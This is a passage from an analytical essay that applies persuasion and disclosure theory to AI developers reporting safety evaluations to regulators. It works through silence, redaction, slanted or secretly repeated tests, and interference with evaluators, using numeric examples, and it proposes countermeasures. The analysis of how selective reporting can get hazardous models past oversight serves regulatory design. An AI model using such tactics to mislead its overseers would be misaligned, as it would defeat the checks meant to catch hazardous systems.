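Demanding a copy of what investors receive would have a limited effect. The regulator could then require nine safe models for each hazardous one among those with promising reports, which would reduce the hazardous models in that group from 7.8 to 3.3. But the developer could still rely on the 30 safe models, because investors don't know which models the regulator has cleared.

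Makris and Renou show that when decisions come in stages, the analysis has to include what later players learn about earlier actions. In their opening example, two players move one after the other. If the mediator recommends complete plans at the outset, each player gets 1 in the only equilibrium. If the second player can see the first player's move, both can get 2. To capture all the possible effects of information, the analysis has to let the mediator make new recommendations at each stage. An AI model that goes from a limited preview to general release would need the same treatment.

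### Which combinations of beliefs are possible

In the arrangement above, the regulator's beliefs and the investors' beliefs each average to 0.3. That would be the only requirement if there were one reader, but with two it is necessary and not sufficient.

Suppose that, for half of its models, the developer wants the regulator to believe the probability of hazard is 0.1 and investors to believe it is 0.5. For the other half, it wants the reverse. Each audience's beliefs average to 0.3, but no reports can produce this combination. The regulator would believe 0.1 for exactly the models for which investors believe 0.5, so the share of hazardous models in that group would have to be both 10 percent and 50 percent.

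This is an instance of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem of 1976, by which people who start from the same prior cannot hold different posteriors if those posteriors are common knowledge. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, extend the theorem to cases where the readers know something about each other's beliefs but not everything. For two readers and two types, their extension matches a condition that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera had found in 1995. Take any set A of beliefs for the regulator and any set B for investors. A joint distribution of beliefs is possible exactly when, for every such choice,

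P(hazardous, regulator in A) − P(hazardous, investors in B) ≤ P(regulator in A, investors not in B),

and the same holds with the two readers swapped.

We can show that the condition is necessary by dividing the hazardous models that have the regulator in A into two groups. The first group also has investors in B, so it can be no larger than the set of all hazardous models with investors in B. The second group has investors outside B. Proving that the condition is sufficient takes more mathematics.

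Each probability on the left is a reader's average belief within the set, multiplied by how often the belief falls there. In the example, let A contain only 0.5 and B only 0.1. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2, so both readers must be at 0.5 together at least 20 percent of the time, but under the impossible plan they never are.

One workable plan meets this limit exactly. Both readers put the probability of hazard at 0.5 for 20 percent of models, all of which are hazardous, and at 0.1 for another 20 percent, all of which are safe. They disagree about the other 60 percent, half in each direction, and one in six of those models is hazardous. So the developer can make the two audiences disagree more often than they agree, although readers who shared their beliefs with each other would learn the truth 40 percent of the time.

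More informative reports limit how often readers can disagree. Arieli and colleagues consider two equally likely types and two readers who each end up assigning probability r or 1 − r to the first type, where r is above one half. The readers must agree with probability at least 2r − 1, so they can disagree at most two-thirds of the time when r is 2/3, and at most a fifth of the time when r is 0.9.

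With three audiences, such as the government, the public and investors, checking each pair is not enough. Arieli and colleagues give a condition that works for any number of audiences. It involves a dealer who knows every audience's belief and trades contracts that pay 1 if the model is hazardous. The dealer can buy from or sell to each audience at a price equal to that audience's own probability of hazard. No audience expects to gain or lose on these trades, so the dealer can't expect a profit either. A joint distribution of beliefs is possible exactly when no such trading plan would guarantee the dealer an expected profit.

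Their example has two equally likely types and three readers whose beliefs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reports can produce such beliefs in any two of the readers, but not in all three, because the dealer could then make a profit. If the dealer sells a contract to each reader with a belief above 2/3 and buys one from each reader with a belief below 1/3, the dealer on average takes in 2/3 and pays out at most 5/9, for a profit of at least 1/9. Arieli and colleagues also prove that if the reports are at all informative and every reader's belief follows the same distribution, the beliefs cannot be independent once there are enough readers. A developer can therefore give unrelated impressions of a model to a few audiences, but not to an unlimited number.

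### Audiences that respond to each other

In the examples above, investors and the regulator cared only about the model, but two national regulators might also care about each other's decisions. Suppose each gains an extra 0.2 when both release a model, perhaps because they can share the work of monitoring it. With a public report, the developer can then get up to 31.8 percent of hazardous models released in both countries, compared with 25.9 percent when the regulators ignore each other. If each instead loses 0.2 when both release a model, the developer does best with private reports that never mislead both regulators about the same hazardous model, and each country releases up to 20.7 percent of hazardous models.

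This follows the pattern Bergemann and Morris describe, in which a designer prefers public reports when players want to act alike and private ones when they want to act differently. Here the choice between public and private reports changes the ceiling by less than a percentage point in either case. Whether the regulators want to match or avoid each other matters much more.

The figure of 31.8 percent also assumes that the regulators settle on the outcome the developer prefers. After the good report, the probability of hazard is 0.12, so a regulator that expected the other to block would lose by releasing alone. Both blocking is therefore also an equilibrium. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva) extends concavification to such problems, including ones where players settle on the worst outcome for the designer. This requires tracking each player's beliefs about the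 type and about the other players' beliefs.

### Where the Bayes welfare set stops applying

Doval and Smolin assume a single outside observer, and a type's payoff depends on that observer's belief. Their model also covers several audiences if they share a prior and all read the same public report, because they then share a posterior too. A type's payoff at each posterior can combine the reactions of the regulator, the public and investors. Doval and Eilat prove that, under a public report, audiences that care only about the type and their own action behave like one decision maker whose payoff is the sum of theirs.

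Private reports break this link, because the developer's payoff then depends on a combination of beliefs. If the developer in the funding example succeeds only when a model wins both release and funding, no single belief leads to success, so the Bayes welfare set is the single point (0, 0). With private reports, the developer succeeds with 3/7 of safe models and 7/27 of hazardous ones. A regulator that used the Bayes welfare set to judge what the developer could achieve would conclude that these success rates were impossible.

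The linear programme covers private reports. With two types and two audiences, each audience choosing between two actions, it has eight unknowns, one for each combination of a type and a pair of recommendations. Adding the public as a third audience with two actions raises the number to sixteen, and each further audience of this kind doubles it.

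## Reporting without a binding rule: silence, redaction and influence

A developer usually sees its test results before it decides what to publish, and no rule adopted in advance binds that decision. What the regulator can learn then depends largely on whether it can check what the developer publishes. If the regulator can check, the lack of a binding rule may hurt the developer and help the regulator.

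### Why silence can give a bad result away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's work on warranties and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may be unable to hide poor quality by saying nothing. Economists call this argument unravelling.

Suppose a test has four equally likely results, which would put the probability of hazard at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The regulator's prior is their average, 0.3. The regulator sets tighter limits on a model's use the more likely it thinks a hazard is, so the developer always wants the regulator's estimate to be lower. If all developers kept quiet, the estimate would stay at 0.3, and a developer with either of the two better results would gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, silence implies a result of 0.4 or 0.6, which averages 0.5, so a developer with the 0.4 result also gains by publishing. Only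 developers with the worst result stay silent, so the regulator ends up knowing as much as it would if the law required publication.

The argument needs five premises, and an AI developer could break any of them.

- *The developer has a result, and the regulator knows it.* Otherwise silence might mean that nobody ran the test.
- *The regulator can check a published result.* The developer may leave a result out but cannot invent one.
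- *Publishing is free.* A developer that would give away trade secrets by publishing has an innocent reason for silence.
- *The regulator knows which results the developer likes.* If some developers wanted their models to look dangerous, perhaps to impress investors, silence could hide good news as well as bad.
- *The regulator draws the right conclusion from silence, and the developer expects it to.* A developer that expects a trusting reader has no reason to publish a mediocre result.

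With a single release threshold of 0.1, the regulator would allow release for only the first of the four results. Developers with the other three gain nothing by publishing, so the process may stop early, but the regulator makes the same decisions as if it had seen every result.

Suppose every model in the main example has a conclusive test result. Developers with safe models publish, so silence proves that a model is hazardous, and the regulator gets 0.70, the same payoff as under full disclosure. When the developer could choose a binding rule, the regulator got nothing. That rule gave the same report to all the safe models and 7/27 of the hazardous ones, which required the developer to withhold its proof that the safe models were safe. A developer that is free to publish will use that proof, so the hazardous models can no longer pass as safe.

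### When there may be nothing to publish

Ronald Dye objected in 1985 that investors often don't know whether a company's manager has any information. A manager can prove what a document contains by showing it, but can hardly prove that no document exists, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news by staying silent.

Suppose that a conclusive result exists for 80 percent of safe models and 80 percent of hazardous ones, and that developers publish every result that shows a model to be safe and hide the rest. Of 100 models, 56 are safe and have a published result. The other 44 are 14 safe models without a conclusive result, 6 hazardous models without one, and 24 hazardous models whose developers are hiding one. The probability of hazard after silence is 30/44, or about 0.68. The regulator blocks all 44, including the 14 safe models, so the probability of release is 0.56. Hiding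 the bad results gains the developers nothing here, because the regulator would have blocked an untested model anyway.

Now let the prior be 0.05, so that the regulator would release a model it knew nothing about. If results exist half the time, developers publish proof of safety for 475 of every 1,000 models. The other 525 include all 50 hazardous ones, so the probability of hazard after silence is 0.095. The regulator releases every model, including 25 whose developers hold proof of a hazard.

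If results exist for 60 percent of models, developers publish proof of safety for 570 of every 1,000. The silent group shrinks to 430 but still includes the 50 hazardous models, so the probability of hazard after silence rises to 0.116 and the regulator refuses release. The regulator's decision changes when results exist for 10/19 of models, or about 53 percent. At 60 percent, the 380 safe models in the silent group could lose their release because other developers are testing more.

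A rule that developers must say whether a result exists, without having to publish it, would let outsiders distinguish withheld results from missing ones. They would infer that a developer that admits to having a result but won't show it has a hazardous model, and they would keep their prior belief about a model with no result.

| Prior | Chance that a result exists | Posterior after silence | Models released | Regulator's payoff | Models released if developers must say whether a result exists | Regulator's payoff with that duty |
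|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 80% | 0.68 | 56% | 0.56 | 56% | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.095 | 100% | 0.50 | 97.5% | 0.725 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.116 | 57% | 0.57 | 97% | 0.77 |

In each row, the duty gives the regulator exactly what compulsory publication would. In the last row it also helps developers, because the regulator can once again release the untested models. In the top row it changes no release decision, because the regulator blocks release whether the probability of hazard is 0.3, 0.68 or 1. It would still matter to an agency that acts only when that probability reaches 0.9, because the agency could now identify the 24 models with hidden results.

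At the lower prior, a second outcome is also stable if developers have no duty to say whether a test result exists. If no developer ever publishes, silence leaves the regulator's belief at 0.05 and the regulator allows every release, so a developer with proof of safety has no need to show it. This could happen even in an industry that tested nearly all its models. The duty would prevent it, because a developer that admitted having a result but didn't publish it would invite suspicion.

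The duty gives developers a reason not to test when the prior is 0.05, because the regulator then releases any untested model but releases a tested one only if it is safe. The regulator could threaten to refuse untested models, but developers may doubt that it would, because releasing one is worth 0.5 to it. A duty to test would be more reliable. Someone, such as an outside evaluator or the keeper of a register like those for clinical trials, must also be able to confirm that a missing result really is missing.

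Developers do redact results, and this raises a related problem. A marked redaction shows the reader that something exists, which removes Dye's uncertainty, but the reader may not know why the developer removed it. Suppose every model has a conclusive result, and genuine trade secrets force developers to redact a fifth of the results for safe models. Developers with hazardous models redact theirs and give the same reason. At a prior of 0.3, safe models with redacted results make up 0.14 of all models and hazardous ones make up 0.30, so the probability of hazard after a redaction is again 0.68. A genuine need for secrecy in a fifth of cases therefore hides bad news as much as a missing result in a fifth of cases does. Requiring developers to say that the test took place would not help this time. The regulator would need to see the redacted passage, or hear from someone it trusts who has.

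### Choosing the test and keeping the option of silence

Developers also choose which tests to run. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz study a seller who picks a test and can then withhold the result from a buyer who cannot be sure whether one exists. They find that the seller ends up choosing the test that gives the buyer the lowest possible opinion of the product when no result is reported. They call this the minimum principle.

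The earlier example of three equally likely types, with safety scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, shows why. A model's chance of release equals the score the regulator expects it to have. Suppose tests yield a result 80 percent of the time, and the regulator learns which test the developer ran only if the developer publishes the result. If the regulator expects a test that singles out the best models, a model with no published result has about a 0.32 chance of release, and the developer's average chance is 0.5. The developer can raise that average to about 0.55 by secretly switching to a test that singles out the worst models. It would publish passes, which each give a 0.75 chance of release, and withhold fails. The regulator, unaware of the switch, would still give a model with no published result a 0.32 chance.

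The regulator will come to expect the switch, and silence will then give the developer only about a 0.21 chance of release. The developer's average chance of release returns to 0.5, and it gains nothing by switching again. The developer is no better off, but the regulator learns which models to worry about most. A pass-fail test is enough, because the developer only needs to know whether reporting its result would give it a better chance of release than silence.

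That outcome depends on the developer gaining from each improvement in its expected score. If release is all-or-nothing, the developer has a reason to slant the test instead. With a prior of 0.3 and results available 80 percent of the time, it would choose a test that works like its best binding rule and publish only the passes. This gets 62 percent of models released (0.8 × 7/9), compared with 56 percent under a conclusive test, and the regulator's payoff falls from 0.56 to 0. A regulator in this position would gain far more from choosing the test than from requiring the developer to publish the results of a test it chose itself.

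If a result always exists, the developer's release rate rises to 7/9, the same as under a binding rule. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, prove more generally that a sender who designs its own experiments and may hide the findings can do as well as with full commitment if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing" action. The sender must not prefer this action, in any state, to any of the actions taken under the binding rule. Blocking is such an action here. The developer has to publish the design of the slanted test along with the pass, and the regulator treats silence as a fail, so a promise to publish would not raise the release rate further.

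A developer might also run further tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* finds that, when payoffs are monotone, a sender can be sure of its full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium only if its best experiment leads to "credible" beliefs, at which it could not gain by disclosing more. Certainty about the type is always credible, and so is any belief that gives the sender its best possible outcome. The developer's best rule leads either to a belief of 1, which is certainty, or to a belief of 0.1, which gives the developer its best outcome. Its payoff therefore doesn't fall below 7/9 when the regulator allows for hidden tests.

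### Reports that nobody can check

If the regulator cannot check anything, it has only the developer's word. Economists call this cheap talk, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In the main example, cheap talk cannot lead to release. The regulator's posteriors must average to 0.3, so at least one statement leaves it at 0.3 or higher, and it blocks release. If any other statement led to release, every developer would make that statement instead, whatever its model's type.

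A developer's statements are more credible when it bears enough of the harm that releasing a hazardous model would cost it more than it gained. It would then want the regulator to block that model and could say so. Below that level of liability, it still profits from releasing a hazardous model and will call it safe. In this example, making the developer pay damages equal to half its gain would not make its statements any more informative.

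Committing the developer to run a good test doesn't help either if the developer can misreport the result. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) studies senders who can do this, such as financial firms whose investment advice may not match their own research departments' findings. For cases with two possible states, the paper gives a method for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the sender's preferences may depend on which state is true. If the developer wants release regardless of the truth, even a perfect test would leave the regulator's beliefs unchanged.

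Many real reports can be only partly verified. A regulator might be able to check a score but not how hard the evaluators tried. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) models this by giving the sender a set of permitted messages for each thing it might have learned. The set can range from only the truth to every possible message. The sender also chooses in secret how much to learn. The paper connects tighter limits on misreporting with greater commitment power, and examines which limits are best for each side. Some limits let the sender obtain the same outcome as under Bayesian persuasion, while others lead it to learn everything and disclose it. A regulator's rules about which claims need evidence can therefore also affect what developers choose to learn.

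### An evaluator that may give way

Suppose an evaluator has announced how it will report, but the developer might be able to interfere. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models a sender who announces an institution's official reporting procedure. The institution follows the procedure with probability x. Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and chooses the report. The receiver sees the report but not which of them produced it. The model reduces to full commitment when x is 1 and to cheap talk when x is 0.

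Whenever the developer can interfere, it will send "no concern". The most convincing official procedure is full disclosure, under which every safe model gets "no concern" and hazardous models get it only through interference, with probability 1 − x. The regulator permits release if hazardous models make up at most a tenth of those with the good report:

0.3(1 − x) ≤ (0.1 / 0.9) × 0.7, which gives 1 − x ≤ 7/27, or x ≥ 20/27.

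A report of safety can therefore persuade the regulator only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of escaping the developer's influence. Below that, the regulator ignores the report and blocks every model.

Above the cutoff, interference does not lower the developer's payoff, and the regulator's payoff stays at zero. The developer wants 7/27 of hazardous models to get the good report, and it can reach that share through any mixture of interference and official leniency. If x is 1, the official procedure clears 26 percent of hazardous models. At 0.9 it clears about 18 percent, at 0.8 about 7 percent, and at 20/27 none. A strict official procedure may therefore mean that the developer expects to interfere.

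The developer's release rate is 7/9 down to the cutoff and zero below it. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that such collapses occur, for some prior and some value of x, unless the sender could get its best outcome by revealing every state. They rarely occur at full credibility. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, also by Lipnowski and colleagues, links this to ties. It shows that the sender's payoff is robust to a very small chance of covert manipulation when that payoff doesn't depend on how the receiver breaks ties. The payoff results also hold if the sender learns, before announcing the procedure, whether it will be able to interfere.

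The next table gives the cutoff for other release thresholds. The last column replaces the conclusive evidence with the earlier test that flags 80 percent of hazardous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and assumes that interference turns a fail into a pass.

| Release threshold | Least chance of escaping influence, with conclusive evidence | Least chance of escaping influence, with the 80 percent test |
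|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.6% | No report persuades |
| 0.05 | 87.7% | No report persuades |
| 0.10 | 74.1% | 95.7% |
| 0.20 | 41.7% | 56.2% |

With the weaker test, even a 5 percent chance of interference makes a pass worthless at a threshold of 0.1, because the test's own misses already account for most of the error the regulator can accept. Independence and accuracy can partly substitute for each other, so a regulator that has to rely on poor tests needs its evaluators to be more independent than a regulator with good tests does.

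The analysis makes the strong assumption that the regulator knows x. Suppose the regulator believes x is 0.8 when it is really 0.6, and the developer sets the official procedure to suit that mistaken belief. About 44 percent of hazardous models would then get the good report, and the regulator would lose 0.5 on average for each model it considers.

In some problems, a weaker institution leaves the receiver better off. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 0 otherwise. If the bank is fully independent, the leader has it blur the news in both directions, and the firm invests 1.5 on average and earns 1/4, the same as with no report. If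 the bank is independent only two-thirds of the time, the firm would no longer trust good news from that procedure enough to invest 2, so the leader prefers full disclosure as the official procedure. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

This can happen because the leader was hiding some bad news that the firm could use, and now reveals it to keep the good news credible. The developer in the main example has no such news to reveal, since its bad report already proves the hazard. A regulator with a third option, such as a restricted release, might be in the firm's position. Even then, the gain disappears once x falls below two-thirds, when the leader does best to reveal nothing.

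### When only the totals are public

A regulator that cannot see how a developer assigns reports to test results may still be able to count how many of each report it issues. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a disclosure rule credible if the sender cannot gain by reassigning the reports while keeping the number of each the same. A university that has published its grade distribution can't give everyone an A without being found out, but it could give the As to the wrong students.

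Their main example is a used-car seller with the same numbers as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, where 30 percent of cars are good and buyers want at least an even chance of getting a good one. The seller's best binding rule therefore passes 60 percent of cars, including all the good ones. But the seller gets the same price for any car it sells and values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one, so it would do better to fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones. The pass rate would still be 60 percent, but buyers foresee the swap and buy nothing.

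A school that wants employers to hire its students faces the same numbers but gains more from placing an able student than a weak one. Swapping their grades would lower the school's payoff, so its best binding rule is also credible. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when the sender can't raise its payoff through such a swap or a longer chain of swaps among several types.

In the main example, the developer gets a payoff of 1 from any release, so swapping a safe model for a hazardous one doesn't change its payoff. Lin and Liu show that every disclosure rule is credible in such cases. The developer could therefore reach its release rate of 7/9 by committing only to how often it reports "no concern".

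That conclusion is fragile because the developer is only indifferent to swapping reports between safe and hazardous models. Suppose hazardous models are more capable and earn 1.2 when released, while safe ones earn 1. Under the best binding rule, the developer would release 70 safe models and 7.8 hazardous ones out of every 100. By moving "no concern" from 22.2 of the safe models to the remaining hazardous ones, it could raise its earnings from 79.3 to 83.8 without changing the total number of each report. Hazardous models would then make up 39 percent of releases. The regulator would expect this and block everything, as the car buyers did. If liability made hazardous models worth slightly less to the developer than safe ones, the developer would be in the school's position, and checking the totals would be enough to make it follow the rule. Modest liability, which does not make cheap talk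 credible, could therefore make reports credible once the regulator can count them.

Counting also works only when there are many reports. Lin and Liu's model has a continuum of objects, and they show that large finite samples come close to it. A regulator that sees one favourable report on a single frontier model learns nothing about how often the developer gives such reports. The idea is better suited to an outside evaluator that grades many companies' models than to a developer that releases a few models a year.

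Another test of whether a sender will keep to its rule is whether it would regret doing so. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion*, require that the sender never has to send a report that leaves it worse off than staying silent. In their example, a credit agency gains 1 from a small loan and 10 from a large one, and a lender with no report would make a small loan. The agency's best binding rule reveals everything and is worth 5, but it requires the agency to expose bad borrowers who would otherwise have got a small loan. If the agency may never do that, the most it can get is 25/7, or about 3.6.

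The developer's best rule passes this test, because a developer that reports "concern" does no worse than if it had stayed silent. The regulator would block the model either way. But a developer with a hazardous model would still rather report "no concern", so passing the test is a weak reason to trust that it will follow the rule. The test is more useful for spotting promises that a developer is especially unlikely to keep, such as a promise to publish bad news about a model that the regulator has already released.

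### What people do in experiments

Unravelling requires readers to be suspicious of silence, and laboratory subjects often aren't suspicious enough. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), a sender sees a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver guesses the number and earns more the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more when the guess is high. In theory, only a sender with a 1 should be willing to stay silent, so receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

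Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions closely matched how much they withheld, which suggests that they were taking advantage of the receivers' trust. Hazards from frontier models may take a long time to appear, so feedback is likely to be slow, and a regulator may be in a similar position to the less sceptical subjects. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers "understand the sound of silence".

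A regulator that ignores silence loses more as testing improves, because better testing helps only a regulator that reads silence correctly. Suppose the prior probability of hazard is 0.05, 95 percent of models have a conclusive result, and developers publish only the good ones. The probability of hazard given silence is then about 0.51. A regulator that ignores silence keeps its estimate at 0.05, releases every model and gets an expected payoff of 0.50, while one that reads silence correctly gets about 0.90.

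Fréchette and colleagues ran their experiments on commitment and verifiability with 384 New York University students in 24 sessions. An urn held two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The sender first chose a reporting rule, which the receiver could see, then learned the colour and could secretly revise the rule. The original rule applied with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent. In half of the treatments information was verifiable, meaning senders could hide the colour but not misreport it, and in the others they could send any message. Each session had 25 paid rounds, and the analysis uses the last ten.

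The theory predicts that commitment makes reports more informative when senders can lie, but less informative when they can only hide the truth, because a binding rule lets them withhold good news so that silence doesn't reveal bad news. In the release example with conclusive, verifiable results, the same model predicts full disclosure as long as the chance that the developer's rule binds is below 27/34, or about 79 percent. At that threshold the regulator's payoff drops from 0.70 to about 0.14, and it falls to zero as the chance approaches 100 percent.

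The table measures how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a receiver using Bayes's rule would make. The correlation is 1 under full disclosure and 0 when the reports are useless.

| Chance that the first choice applies | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
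| 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both sets of results move in the predicted direction, although the decline under verifiable information is only about a quarter of what the theory predicts. Senders also broke their promises as expected. In the unverifiable treatment at 80 percent, informativeness fell from 0.43 in their first choices to 0.02 in their secret revisions. With verifiable information, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

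Receivers understood that a rule matters less when it is unlikely to apply. When a message, taken at face value, made red the better guess, they guessed red more often if the rule was certain to apply than if it had a 20 percent chance of applying. The difference was 40 percentage points with unverifiable information and 56 points with verifiable information.

The bottom row of the table departs most clearly from the theory. Under full commitment, verifiability should make no difference, yet reports were more than twice as informative when senders could not lie. Receivers' mistakes can't directly explain the gap, because the measure replaces their guesses with correct ones. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of it to senders who ignore their commitment power, a bias they call "commitment blindness". Such senders reveal everything when they can withhold information but not lie, and say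 whatever they like when they can lie.

Commitment blindness may be rarer among frontier developers than among students earning $2 a round, because developers have more at stake and more time to work out a profitable rule. If it does occur among developers, verifiable results would protect a regulator better than the theory predicts, and without them a developer's promise to follow a reporting rule would be worth less.

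## When the reader misjudges the prior or the testing

The ceilings so far assume that the regulator has a sound prior and knows how the developer produced its report, but a real regulator could be wrong about either. A wrong prior raises or lowers the ceilings, while a mistake about the testing can let the developer far exceed them.

### How much depends on the prior

At a release threshold of 0.1, a regulator with prior m releases at most a fraction (1/9) × (1 − m)/m of hazardous models. The table gives this bound for several priors. The last column is calculated assuming that 30 percent of models are hazardous, whatever the regulator believes, and that the developer uses the rule that works best for it given that belief.

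| Regulator's prior | Highest chance of release for a hazardous model | Regulator's actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or lower | 100% | −2.00 |
| 0.15 | 63.0% | −1.00 |
| 0.30 | 25.9% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 11.1% | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 2.8% | 0.63 |

A regulator is worse off if it underestimates the prior probability that a model is dangerous, but better off if it overestimates it. Excess suspicion works like a stricter threshold, and a developer that can choose any reporting rule responds with a more convincing report.

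Too high a prior also hurts a regulator when the test is weak. The test in the running example flags 80 percent of hazardous models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a pass brings the probability of hazard down to 0.1 only if the prior is at most 1/3. A regulator that started at 0.5 would block every model and lose the 0.09 gain from the raw test result.

### Where a prior could come from

A regulator could base its prior for a familiar product on past failure rates, but frontier models are few, each differs from the last, and it may take years to learn which were hazardous. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give a lack of experiments or historical records as one reason rational people start from different priors. They add that Bayesian theory covers how to process new information but offers little guidance on how to form a prior.

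Experts have no agreed measure of risk, as Cotra found, so it is hard to say how far they disagree about any particular model. Their general forecasts about AI would not show the extent of that disagreement, because those forecasts also depend on future systems and on how society responds to them.

Shared evidence removes such disagreement only slowly. Suppose one expert starts with a 0.15 probability of hazard and another with 0.5. After a pass on the running test, their probabilities fall to 0.04 and 0.18, so the first would release the model and the other would block it. A second, independent pass brings the more worried expert down to 0.05. Both would now release the model, although the ratio between their odds of hazard is the same as at the start.

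A regulator could therefore ask which priors would justify release instead of choosing a single prior. One pass justifies release for any prior up to 0.33, and two independent passes justify it for any prior up to 0.69. Experts would then only have to say whether their prior is above or below the relevant threshold.

### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Alonso and Câmara study a sender and a receiver who know that their priors differ. Neither rules out any type, and both agree on how likely each report is for each type. One side's posterior then determines the other's, whatever the disclosure rule. With two types, the regulator's odds that the model is hazardous always equal the developer's odds times a constant, the regulator's prior odds divided by the developer's.

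Suppose the developer's prior is 0.1 and the regulator's is 0.3. A report that lowers the regulator's belief to 0.1 then lowers the developer's to 0.028. The developer's best rule does not change, and the ceiling of 7/27 still holds because it depends only on the regulator's prior. Alonso and Câmara write that disagreement does not give the sender "more ways" to persuade.

This disagreement does change what the developer expects. The developer expects to win release 92.6 percent of the time, while the regulator expects 77.8 percent. The developer also expects the regulator's average belief to fall from 0.3 to about 0.17, because it thinks the regulator is too pessimistic and that evidence will correct this. The regulator expects the average to stay at 0.3.

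With three or more types, disagreement can give a developer a new reason to disclose. Alonso and Câmara's example concerns a politician and a bureaucrat, but its numbers also fit the earlier models with safety scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, where the chance of release equals the expected score. The regulator assigns these scores probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, in that order, so silence leads to a 0.7 chance of release. The developer is far more pessimistic. It assigns them probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and so would expect only a 0.1 chance of release under full disclosure.

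The developer's best report reveals only whether the model is of the middle type. The regulator's expected score rises to 0.83 if it isn't and falls to 0.5 if it is. The developer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the model isn't of the middle type, so it expects a 0.8 chance of release. The regulator puts that probability at 0.6, so its expected score still averages 0.7. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the receiver's action depends only on an expected value, a sender can gain in this way for almost every pair of priors.

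The developer may also not know the regulator's prior. Kosterina studies this problem with the example of a drug company and the US Food and Drug Administration, and assumes that the company prepares for the least favourable prior in some set. A developer that did the same, and thought the regulator's prior could be as high as 0.5, would give the good report to only a ninth of hazardous models. If the regulator's prior is in fact 0.3, and that prior is correct, the regulator's payoff rises from 0 to 0.40. A regulator may therefore gain by not disclosing its prior.

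A prior is most harmful when it assigns zero probability to something possible. Galperti (2015), in *Hide or Surprise?*, considers a judge who believes that a defendant caused damage of either $0 or $2, when $1 and $3 are also possible. If the evidence fits both $1 and $2, the judge concludes that the damage was $2. So when a receiver has ruled out a possibility, a sender can hide it by providing evidence that also fits one the receiver accepts.

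The earlier example of an untested hazard worked only for priors up to about 0.078. If the regulator has never thought of the hazard, the developer can get every model with that hazard released, however common such models are, as long as its reports are also consistent with a safe model.

### Hidden selection among tests

Alonso and Câmara's regulator at least knows how the developer produced the report. Suppose instead that the developer secretly repeats the test from the running example five times, with independent errors, and reports a pass if any run passes. Nearly every safe model passes at least once, and so do about 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) of hazardous models.

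A regulator that knows about the five runs calculates the probability of hazard after a reported pass as

(0.3 × 0.672) / (0.3 × 0.672 + 0.7 × 1.000) ≈ 0.224,

and blocks the model. A regulator that assumes a single run puts it at 0.087 and releases the model. Call this second regulator unwary.

| Hidden runs | Hazardous models with a reported pass | Correct posterior after a pass | Unwary regulator's average belief | Unwary regulator's payoff |
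|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.087 | 0.300 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.135 | 0.224 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.173 | 0.193 | −0.62 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.224 | 0.155 | −1.12 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.277 | 0.109 | −1.71 |

With five runs, the unwary regulator's belief ends at 0.087 for 90 percent of models and at 0.774 for the rest, an average of about 0.155. Under Bayes plausibility, the average belief could not fall below the prior if the regulator had the right prior and knew how the developer tests. The developer gets 67 percent of hazardous models released, which is far above the 25.9 percent ceiling and far outside the Bayes welfare set.

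If the regulator knows that the developer ran the test even one extra time, a reported pass no longer justifies release, because 0.135 is above the threshold. Suspicion alone can have the same effect. If the regulator thinks the developer ran the test either once or five times, it must be at least 92.5 percent sure that the test was run once before a pass justifies release. An honest developer that ran the test only once can therefore be refused release if it cannot prove this.

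Publishing every run would avoid the problem. A regulator that saw all five results would release models with at least four passes, and its expected payoff would be 0.62. The selected report of the same five runs adds nothing to an informed regulator's expected payoff and lowers an unwary regulator's by 1.12.

It also helps if the regulator retests each model that arrives with a reported pass and releases only those that pass again. It then releases 90 percent of safe models and 13 percent of hazardous ones, and its payoff is 0.27, even if it never learns about the hidden runs. This works only if errors are independent across runs.

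A regulator that sees many reports might also notice the selection. If the developer ran each test once, at most 90 percent of models would pass on average, even if all were safe. With ten hidden runs, about 97 percent pass.

### Selective reporting on a public leaderboard

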